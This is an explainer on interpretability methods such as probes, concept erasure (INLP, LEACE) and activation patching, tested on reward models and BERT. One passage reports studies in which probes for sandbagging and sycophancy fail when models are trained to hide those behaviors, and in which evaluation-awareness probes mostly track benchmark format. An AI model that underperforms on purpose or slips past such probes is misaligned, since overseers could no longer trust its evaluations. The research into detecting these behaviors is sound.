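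Suppose there are 1,000 answers, half of them true, and the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If a probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 137 bits, for a total of 237. If a second probe gives only 0.6 for the next 400 labels and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is about 471. The second total is higher because that probe needed far more examples to become as good as the first.

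Description length separated real tags from random ones where accuracy failed. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, a large multilayer probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The variational code was 163 kilobits long for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the designs, while description length did so for none.

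*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) answers the objection more directly, by changing the definition of information. An intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to someone who can't break the code. So the theory measures information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

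Here H_V(y | h) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach given h, and H_V(y) is the lowest without h. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(y) − H_V(y | h) is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel's result holds. If V contains only linear probes, the value can be very different.

In the earlier example, the concept was whether two coordinates, each +1 or −1, agree. The mutual information between the coordinates and the concept is 1 bit. The usable information for logistic regression is zero, because its lowest average loss comes from giving every case a probability of one half. A layer that stored the product of the coordinates would raise the usable information to 1 bit without adding anything that wasn't in the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) compares this kind of gain to decrypting a text.

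Linear probes are a natural choice for the final hidden state of a reward model because the reward head is also linear. If a linear probe can predict truth from that state, different head weights would have made the score track truth.

### Baselines from other networks

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of a probe's score depends on training. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, close to the 97.2% and 96.6% for the trained layers. Voita and Titov replaced the layers above the word vectors with random matrices. Tagging accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

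A more useful baseline for a reward model is the language model it started from, because comparing the two isolates what reward training added. MRMBench, Huo and colleagues' benchmark of six qualities, allows a rough version of this comparison. The table gives probe accuracy on the benchmark's easier version, where each quality has two classes. It covers the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows RM-Gemma-2B, the small reward model whose scores looked suspicious earlier.

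| Quality | Plain Llama | QRM | GPM | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 69.8 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 74.4 |

Probes on the plain model average 75.2% accuracy, within 2.7 points of those on one reward model and 4.4 points of those on the other. For correctness, the gaps are 0.9 and 3.2 points. So most of what these probes detect does not come from reward training.

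The probes may detect less than the averages suggest. A reward model with three billion parameters scores within 0.2 points of RM-Gemma-2B on all six qualities, and a third, with 13 billion, has nearly the same six scores in a different order. This strengthens the suspicion that these probes always gave the more common label. Huo and colleagues do not report the accuracy of doing so. If the suspicion is right, a probe that did not use the hidden state would score higher on correctness than those for the plain model and both Llama reward models. The probes were also trained for only one pass over the data, about 100 small steps for correctness, so a better-fitted probe might detect more.

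Harmlessness is the only quality on which all three Llama models score far above the suspected guessing rate of 54.5%. The plain model's margin over that rate is 81% of QRM's and 71% of GPM's. The share is only about half for Gemma 2 27B, where the plain model scored 70.2% on harmlessness and a reward model based on it scored 87.2%. The baselines were trained on preference data according to the paper's main text, but not according to its table captions, so it isn't entirely clear what they are.

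Subtracting one accuracy from another can also hide a change. If reward training removed some information about correctness and added an equal amount of a different kind, the two accuracies would match. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by giving one probe the baseline representation and the other probe both the baseline and the new representation. Any improvement in the second probe must then come from information the baseline lacked.

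Even a perfect comparison of this kind would show only where the information came from, not whether the reward head uses it. The head can rely heavily on information the network learned in pretraining and ignore information that reward training added.

### Distance to a cluster is not reliance

Huo and colleagues propose inference-time probing, a method for identifying which qualities a reward model relies on when it scores a particular answer. They group hidden states by label, compute the center of each group, and measure the distance from a new answer's hidden state to each center. They interpret a small distance to the "harmful" or "harmless" center as a sign that the reward depends more on harmlessness. A request for pipe bomb instructions, for example, produces a hidden state near those centers.

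This inference fails in the earlier two-coordinate example, where the head has w = (1, 0) and truth lies along the second coordinate. Suppose the center for true answers is (1.8, 1). An answer at that point has a distance of zero, which this method interprets as the greatest possible reliance on truth, yet the head ignores truth. Moving the answer to (1.8, 5) raises the distance to 4 but leaves the reward unchanged. Movement in the head's null space affects the distance as much as movement that changes the reward. In the pipe-bomb case, the distance may show only that the text is about something dangerous.

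When the researchers trained a policy and discarded answers that were far from every center, its win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. This is decent evidence that distance helps identify unreliable rewards. But answers far from every center are probably unusual, and a reward model could be unreliable on unusual answers no matter what it relies on.

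They also trained ten reward models of different sizes on different amounts of preference data, and found that probe accuracy on each quality correlated above 0.8 with how well the resulting policies did on that quality. A larger model or more data could improve both the probe's accuracy and the reward model's rankings, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward depended on the information the probe detected.

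### Probes that read the surrounding text

A probe can pass a control task and still detect the wrong thing. Suppose the false answers in a dataset contain more hedging words than the true ones. A probe that detects hedging will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will have high selectivity. It will probably have a short description length too, because hedging is easy to learn.

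The 2026 study *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined this problem in probes for three behaviors of language models: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Sometimes the text reveals the behavior, as when a system prompt tells the model to underperform or the model's written reasoning mentions a plan to. When the researchers filtered out such text, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviors without putting them into words. On these models, the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89.

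Other studies have found similar problems. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words cut the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test responded mostly to the standard format of benchmark questions.

A probe that had lost its only cue should drop to chance, but these probes fell below 0.10, which means they still separated the two classes with the labels reversed. So the hidden states still differed between malicious and harmless requests, though perhaps because of other words that the researchers had left in. A failed probe shows that its particular direction doesn't track the concept reliably, but the hidden state may still contain the concept.

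A truth probe on a reward model faces the same risk, since the reward model receives the prompt as well as the answer. If the false answers came from prompts that asked for a mistake, the probe may be detecting that request. The matched pairs suggested earlier would remove most of these cues if both answers in each pair had the same prompt.

### Changing the head without changing the probe

Control tasks, description length, baselines and text filters are all worth using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends control tasks, simple probes and comparisons with random representations. It also says that probing is inappropriate for claiming that a model uses a property.

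Studies of grammar show that a probe's success can poorly predict a model's behavior. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared what probes recovered about a sentence's structure with whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a closely matched pair. When a probe correctly found the grammatical link that a pair tested, the model preferred the grammatical sentence only 40 to 60% of the time.

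These controls can't show whether the reward depends on the concept a probe finds, and the last layer shows why most clearly. In the "Rome" and "Milan" example, replacing the head w = (1, 0) with w = (1, 0.5) makes the reward depend on truth but leaves every hidden state unchanged. The probe's accuracy, selectivity, description length, usable information and comparison with any baseline therefore stay the same. These measures can help establish that the hidden state encodes truth, but testing whether the score depends on that information requires an intervention, such as the erasure in amnesic probing.

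## Amnesic probing, or removing a concept and measuring the change

Amnesic probing erases a concept from a network's hidden states, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how much the output changes. For example, if a language model uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once its hidden states no longer separate nouns from verbs. Elazar and colleagues developed the method on BERT, a language model whose hidden states have 768 coordinates.

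The hard part of amnesic probing is erasing all of the concept without removing other information. If some of the concept survives, the network can appear not to use it when it does. Removing other information can make the network appear to depend on a concept it ignores.

### Projecting out one probe after another

Elazar and colleagues erased concepts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to remove gender from word vectors. To erase truth, INLP fits a linear truth probe and projects its direction out of every hidden state, using the same formula as at the last layer. The first probe then gives every state the same score, but a new probe can often still detect truth. So INLP fits a second probe to the edited states, projects out its direction too, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the newest probe's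 accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. A probe for a concept with k labels has k directions, so each round can remove up to k directions.

Repeatedly projecting out probe directions can destroy much more than the concept. In the earlier two-coordinate example with Δ = (0, 1), the reward was the first coordinate and did not depend on truth, while the best truth probe pointed along (−0.8, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves a line on which the means of true and false answers still differ. A second round removes that line too, so every answer gets the same reward. Someone who saw only this change in the rewards might wrongly conclude that the reward had depended on truth.

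Elazar and colleagues guarded against this by also removing the same number of random directions. They counted a concept as used only if erasing it did more damage than the random removal. In the two-coordinate example, removing any two independent directions leaves nothing, so random removal would do as much damage as INLP, and the concept would not be counted as used.

Their second control restores the concept. They attached a vector of 32 numbers representing the true label to each erased state, retrained the later layers, and checked whether accuracy recovered. Recovery is meant to show that losing the label is enough to account for the damage. But retraining can teach the model to use a label it did not use before, and a helpful label can make up for the loss of something else. For most concepts, accuracy ended up above its original level.

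### What BERT's word predictions depended on

In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased concepts from BERT's final hidden states, so only the word-prediction layer came afterwards. BERT's input was the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, and it got about 94% of words right before any erasure. The results in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions. Dependency labels mark a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

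| Concept | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
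| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a concept that probes can decode but the model apparently doesn't use. Probes identified them with 85% and 83% accuracy, far above the 59% from guessing, yet erasing them left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. By contrast, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.

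BERT's mistakes are further evidence that it had lost information about parts of speech in particular. When the experiment hid the word BERT had to predict, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners (words like "the") from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". General damage to the hidden states would not obviously turn function words into nouns, verbs and adjectives.

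Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a concept's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.09 (p = 0.87). This is weak support for a general claim, because they tested only six concepts and the drop in word-prediction accuracy partly reflects how many directions INLP removed. If importance is measured as the extra damage compared with random removal, the same table gives a rank correlation of about 0.58, which isn't statistically significant either. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because probes decode them well but the output doesn't depend on them, and one such case is enough to show that a concept can be decodable without being used.

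Even that result depends on whether BERT can see the word. When it can, it can do well mostly by copying, and knowing where a phrase ends doesn't help it copy. With the word hidden, accuracy starts at 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases start lowers it to 56.9%, against 57.5% for random removal, and erasing information about where they end lowers it to 56.2%, against 57.3%. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues also erased phrase boundaries at earlier layers with the word hidden, and found that the middle layers mattered most. So the original result supports only the conclusion that BERT's last layer doesn't need phrase boundaries to repeat a word it can see.

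### When the eraser breaks the model

The dependency labels are an example of how INLP can fail. Its 18 rounds with 41 labels gave a count of 738 directions out of the 768 available. This count overstates how much was removed, because directions from different rounds can overlap. Random removal cut accuracy to 12.3%, and erasing the labels cut it to 7.1%. With the word hidden, the count was 820, more directions than the state has, and both kinds of removal cut accuracy to 4.67%. The model barely worked in either condition, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether it used dependency labels. Giving the true labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

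Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six concepts. They measured the damage directly by computing the rank of the hidden states, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Erasing dependency labels with INLP lowered the rank from 739 to 110.

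In the rerun, random removal did *more* damage than INLP for dependency labels and for fine part of speech. By the original rule, this gave no evidence that BERT used either concept. For fine part of speech, the rerun reversed a large effect from the original experiment, where BERT was 44 points more accurate after random removal than after INLP. The main difference was that INLP happened to need 17 rounds instead of 13 before its probes failed. Because four extra rounds can change the result, the test is not a reliable way to tell what a model uses.

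### Erasing the difference between class means

Mean projection removes Δ, the difference of class means, instead of a series of probe directions. With p as Δ scaled to length one, it computes

h′ = h − (p · h)p

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) hid gender in word vectors from linear probes with one projection, which removed the difference between the class means. INLP needed 10 to 15 projections. Its probes were support vector machines, whose direction depends mostly on examples near the boundary between the classes. The means depend on every example, so removing their difference is usually more effective. However, a few extreme examples can pull a mean far from most of its class.

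*LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is linearly erased if and only if its classes have equal means. When the means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, but some linear probe can if they differ. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Equal means are enough because a linear probe's average score for a class is its score at the class mean, and with a convex loss, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than giving every example the score at the shared mean.

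Many different edits make the means equal. The LEACE method, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by mean squared distance. For a concept with two classes it computes

h′ = h − [ (q · (h − μ)) / (q · Δ) ] Δ, with q = Σ⁻¹Δ

where μ is the mean of all the hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. The vector q is the direction of the optimal linear probe from the earlier example. LEACE uses q to measure how much of the concept a state contains, and then moves the state along Δ to remove it. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, q and Δ point the same way and LEACE reduces to mean projection around μ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the common practice of deleting a single concept direction.

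In the example with Δ = (0, 1), both methods change only the second coordinate. Mean projection around μ replaces it with a constant, while LEACE replaces it with a value predicted from the first coordinate, which preserves more of the original state. If true and false answers are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.61 for LEACE and 1.25 for mean projection.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used both methods in their rerun. The table shows BERT's word accuracy in percent after each erasure. The numbers in parentheses are the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy without erasure was 94.1%.

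| Concept | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With the newer methods, random removal has almost no effect, and erasing the concept always has a larger one. This is much better evidence that BERT uses all three concepts, though it comes from one run of each experiment. The effects are also much smaller than before. Erasing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original experiment, 7 with mean projection, and 4 with LEACE.

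The size of an effect therefore depends on the eraser as well as the model. *LEACE* also found this in larger language models. It erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, refitting the eraser at each layer to hidden states that the earlier erasures had changed. The prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, a similar eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods make the class means equal, so most of the difference probably comes from other information that SAL removed.

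Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not rerun the phrase-boundary test because they could not get the data. But INLP's tendency to remove too much is less of a concern for a null result, because it can easily create a false effect but is unlikely to hide a real one. Word prediction also stayed at 94%.

### Concepts that occur together

Using fewer directions does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for truth and one for politeness. True answers lie at (1, 1) or (3, −1), and false ones at (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). The truth coordinate separates them perfectly, with the nearest answers 1 unit from the boundary. A probe along the diagonal (1, 1) also separates them perfectly, but the nearest answers are 1.41 units from its boundary. A support vector machine maximizes this distance, so it learns the diagonal even though politeness adds nothing to its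 accuracy.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this happens whenever another feature also separates the examples closest to the boundary. Suppose an answer has truth coordinate t and politeness coordinate p, and the reward head uses only politeness, so the reward is p. INLP's first projection changes the reward to (p − t)/2, which makes it depend on truth when it did not before.

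Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem using classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because it never varied in their training data. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They then ran INLP on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated. At every level of correlation they tried, erasing negation eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. In two similar experiments on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers had used the concept. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions probably wouldn't expose the error, because the directions INLP removed contained task information and most random directions would not.

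If the four kinds of answer are equally common, mean projection handles the truth and politeness example correctly, because Δ is (4, 0) and contains no politeness. But if 90% of true answers are at (1, 1) and 90% of false answers are at (−1, −1), Δ is (2.4, 1.6). Erasing it also removes some politeness, and any fall in the reward could come from that loss. LEACE has the same problem because it also moves states along Δ.

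In this second case the erasure also leaves some information about truth. Among polite answers, the true ones at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−3, 1) still have different positions after the projection, so a probe fitted only to polite answers would separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this limitation in INLP. After its use on a set of biographies, a linear probe could fail to predict gender across the whole set but still predict it among the nurses.

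*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no eraser can avoid the conflict entirely. Suppose an eraser gives true and false answers the same mean among polite answers, and also among impolite ones. Because true answers are more often polite, the overall means of true and false answers can then match only if polite and impolite answers also have the same mean, which would make politeness no longer linearly readable. The paper presents a version of LEACE that equalizes the means within each group but not overall. For a reward model, it would be simpler to avoid the correlation by using the matched pairs suggested earlier.

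The directions that represent two concepts can overlap even when the concepts are uncorrelated in the data. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the cosine between the directions is ρ, projecting out one leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. With a cosine of 0.6, projecting out the truth direction would remove 36% of the squared length of the politeness direction.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

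INLP, mean projection and LEACE hide a concept only from linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP cut a linear probe's accuracy on gender in word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 81.6% accuracy with a nonlinear classifier after mean projection.

LEACE can leave nonlinear information about a concept in the activations. A linear reward head can't use that information directly, but if the erasure happens in the middle of a network, later layers can make the concept linearly readable again. The earlier concept of whether two coordinates agree is an extreme case. Its class means are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. An MLP in the next layer could still compute the product of the coordinates and pass it on to the reward head, so the score could depend entirely on the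 concept even though the erasure had no effect.

Real networks also rebuild erased concepts. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a numerical property of galaxies after a network's first block. The share of the property's variance that a linear probe could explain fell from 90% to zero, but after the next attention step it was back at 91%, almost the same as without the erasure. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at one layer of the image model DINOv2 while they trained it. A nonlinear probe could still read an image's background at that layer with an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes recovered within two layers. Training with the eraser in place may have encouraged the network to work around it. But Elazar and colleagues saw substantial recovery in BERT without any retraining. After they erased coarse part of speech from any of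 the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

Erasing the concept again at every layer, as *LEACE* did with LLaMA, removes linear traces that reappear, but it can't stop an MLP from using a nonlinear trace within a single layer. Among nonlinear erasers, IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each hidden state toward the probe's decision boundary, and *MANCE* (2026) adds a step that keeps the edited states close to ones the network would naturally produce. But none of these methods guarantees that no nonlinear function can recover the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that such a guarantee is impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, unless the erasure also destroys other information.

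### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the two kinds of error separately. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other concepts. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something unrelated.) They estimate both with validation probes, which they train on separate data and do not use to design the edit.

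An erasure's completeness is 1 if the validation probe then gives each of the concept's values the same probability, and 0 if it still gives one value a probability of 100%. If a concept has two values and the probe still gives one of them a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is 1 if the erasure leaves the validation probe's predictions about another concept unchanged.

Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The target concept was whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other concept was whether the nearer noun, "keys", is singular or plural. At the last layer, INLP's best setting scored only 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the hidden state to the opposite side of each probe's boundary so that a singular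 subject looks plural, scored 1.00 on completeness and 0.72 on selectivity. BERT normally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, but it almost always chose the wrong one when AlterRep was applied at most intervention strengths.

The low score for INLP may partly be an artifact. An English noun is either singular or plural, so no real sentence produces a hidden state with neither value, and the validation probes were never trained on one. They might give confident answers for such states even if nothing about the subject remains. The rest of the network also has to process a state unlike any in its training, so a change in the output could come from the unnatural state instead of the loss of the concept. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE, so their results don't show how completely those methods remove a concept. But for any removal method, it is hard to say what a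 state with no value for the concept should look like.

### When erasing a concept changes nothing

Suppose a researcher uses LEACE to erase truth at layer 15 of a reward model and the scores barely move. Before drawing any conclusion, the researcher should fit fresh probes to the erased states, including nonlinear ones, and check whether linear probes can find truth again at later layers. The researcher can also use the same method at the same layer to erase something known to affect the score, such as answer length. If that doesn't change the scores either, the test may be too weak to detect anything. The researcher should also look at individual pairs of answers, because some scores may rise while others fall, leaving the average the same.

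If the result passes these checks, it is good evidence that the reward model did not need the linear information about truth at that layer to score those answers. It does not show that the model never uses truth. The answers might all be on topics where truth does not affect the score, just as phrase boundaries made no difference when the word was in BERT's input. The network might also read truth from other token positions, or use a backup copy when the first is removed.

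A null result at the final hidden state is easier to interpret because no later layer can rebuild the concept. If the answers are well matched and the concept was removed with LEACE or mean projection, a null result there shows that the head does not add or subtract reward for truth on average. INLP can miss the case described earlier, in which layer 20 has already turned truth into a quality score. This can happen if its probes use only the truth coordinate and it stops while the classes still differ in quality.

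## Patching and steering, and how causal tests mislead

Erasing a concept leaves a hidden state with no value for it, and natural inputs may never produce such a state. Activation patching instead replaces the value with one copied from another run of the same model. Steering pushes the state along a concept direction by a chosen amount. Both give stronger evidence than a probe that a concept is used, but either can produce a false positive or a false negative.

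### Patching in two directions

Suppose a reward model scores "Rome" 3 and "Milan" 1 as the capital of Italy. To patch layer 15, a researcher runs the model on both answers and saves the hidden state at that layer and the last token. The researcher then runs "Rome" again, replaces its layer 15 state with the one saved from "Milan", and runs the later layers. If the score falls from 3 to 1.5, the patch has removed three quarters of the gap between the answers. Patching from a bad run into a good one is called noising. Denoising puts the state from "Rome" into the run on "Milan" and measures how much of the gap returns.

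Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that noising tests whether the original activations were necessary for the good result, while denoising tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two can disagree. Suppose the output is good only if components A and B are both good (an AND gate), or if at least one of them is (an OR gate). Patching A alone then gives these results:

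| | Noising A in a good run | Denoising A in a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | breaks the output | no change |
| OR gate | no change | restores the output |

Patching can only locate the parts of a model that handle differences between the inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between them can locate the parts that handle the landmark, but not the parts that recognize English or a question about location, since the prompts share those features. As with erasure, a true and a false answer should therefore differ as little as possible apart from their truth.

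A narrower patch changes only the component along one direction. If v has length one, patching from run A into run B gives

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

A patch that merely disrupts the computation can look successful in either direction, because it might pull an unusually low score up toward the average or an unusually high one down. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a similar problem in language models, where general damage makes a model less confident in a wrong answer and so appears to help the right one. A simple control is to patch between two false answers, such as "Milan" and "Naples". This should not raise the score much.

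Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. It tests sufficiency, meaning whether a push of that size along v is enough to change the output. A change in the output doesn't show that the model normally relies on v. Projecting v out, as in amnesic probing, tests necessity.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Suppose layer 10 encodes truth in two coordinates, both +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and an MLP in layer 20 adds a point to the score if either coordinate is positive. Setting one coordinate to zero or noising it changes no scores, because the other is still positive for true answers. A researcher who ran only these tests would wrongly conclude that truth doesn't affect the reward. Denoising one coordinate in a false answer adds the point, and setting both coordinates to zero removes it from true answers, so either test reveals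 the effect.

Language models can also compensate by changing what later layers do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's original top answer.

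In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so an edit that would otherwise lower the score by 1 point would lower it by only about 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this behavior, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

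Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after replacing the output of a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). They define

self-repair = (change in the output) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token and replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. On ordinary training text across several model families, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

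Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalization alone. Removing a component often makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalization divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose a reward model has b = 0, and an edit removes a contribution of 0.5 from a score of 4. If the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, the new score is 1.02 × 3.5 = 3.57, a fall of 0.43 instead of 0.5. For a score of −4, the same edit gives 1.02 × (−4.5) = −4.59, a fall of 0.59. Rescaling therefore makes the fall smaller when the score is positive and larger when it is negative.

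Adjacent layers also partly undo each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. The vectors that neighboring layers added to the residual stream had an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it sometimes made the next layer add part of it back, though the researchers caution that such an extreme edit may trigger a different mechanism.

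This kind of correction can weaken steering. If a layer responds to a small push u by adding λu, the push that remains is (1 + λ)u. Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ for the fifty directions in which the preceding layer's output was strongest, which accounted for only a little over 15% of its variance. Where correction occurred, the values clustered around −1, which cancels the push, and around 0.5, which amplifies it by half. They suggest that this may be why some steering experiments have had to set features to as much as ten times their highest natural value, but they didn't test the idea. Correction also means that a probe at one layer can detect information that the next layer removes.

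A researcher can detect compensation by repeating an edit while holding all later attention and MLP outputs, and the normalization's divisor, at their values from the unedited run. If the score changes much more than it does when the later layers run freely, those layers were compensating for the edit.

That check can fail when a concept affects the score only through later layers. In the earlier example, layer 20 turned truth into a quality score, so freezing that layer would block the only path from truth to the reward. In such cases, a researcher should try denoising, or erase the concept at every layer and token position where a probe can find it.

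### A patch that creates its own effect

Compensation makes used concepts look unused. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching can lead to the opposite error, in which an unused concept looks used.

Suppose a model has hidden state h = (a, b) and outputs b. The concept sets a to +1 or −1, while b is always 0, so the output never depends on the concept. Suppose we then patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from a state with a = 1 into one with a = −1. Their components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1). This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1.

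| Patch | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal patch works because it combines coordinate a, which tracks the concept but can't affect the output, with coordinate b, which could affect the output but otherwise never varies. The difference in a determines the size of the edit, and half of that edit goes into b. Replacing the whole state sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0, so the output doesn't change, which shows that the patch's effect came from changing b.

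Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When given a sentence that names Mary and John and stops just as John is handing something over, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient, relying partly on which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer as intended. They ran it on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the inner activations of that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

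The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the model on average has no preference, and above 100% it favors the wrong name. For the MLP, the "part that later weights read" excludes directions that its output weights ignore. For the residual stream, that part excludes directions ignored by three attention heads important for choosing the name.

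| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the patched direction that could not affect the output. Replacing all of the MLP's activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all the patches had similarly large effects except the one along the ignored part. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, since all the information at a token position has to pass through it.

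That advice doesn't protect a researcher at the final hidden state of a reward model, where only the head uses the state, and it uses only one direction, w. Suppose the hidden states of true and false answers differ by Δ and w · Δ = 0, so the head doesn't use truth. Patching from a true answer into a false one along the direction midway between Δ and w still raises the reward, by half the product of the lengths of w and Δ. A search for the direction with the largest effect would find this one.

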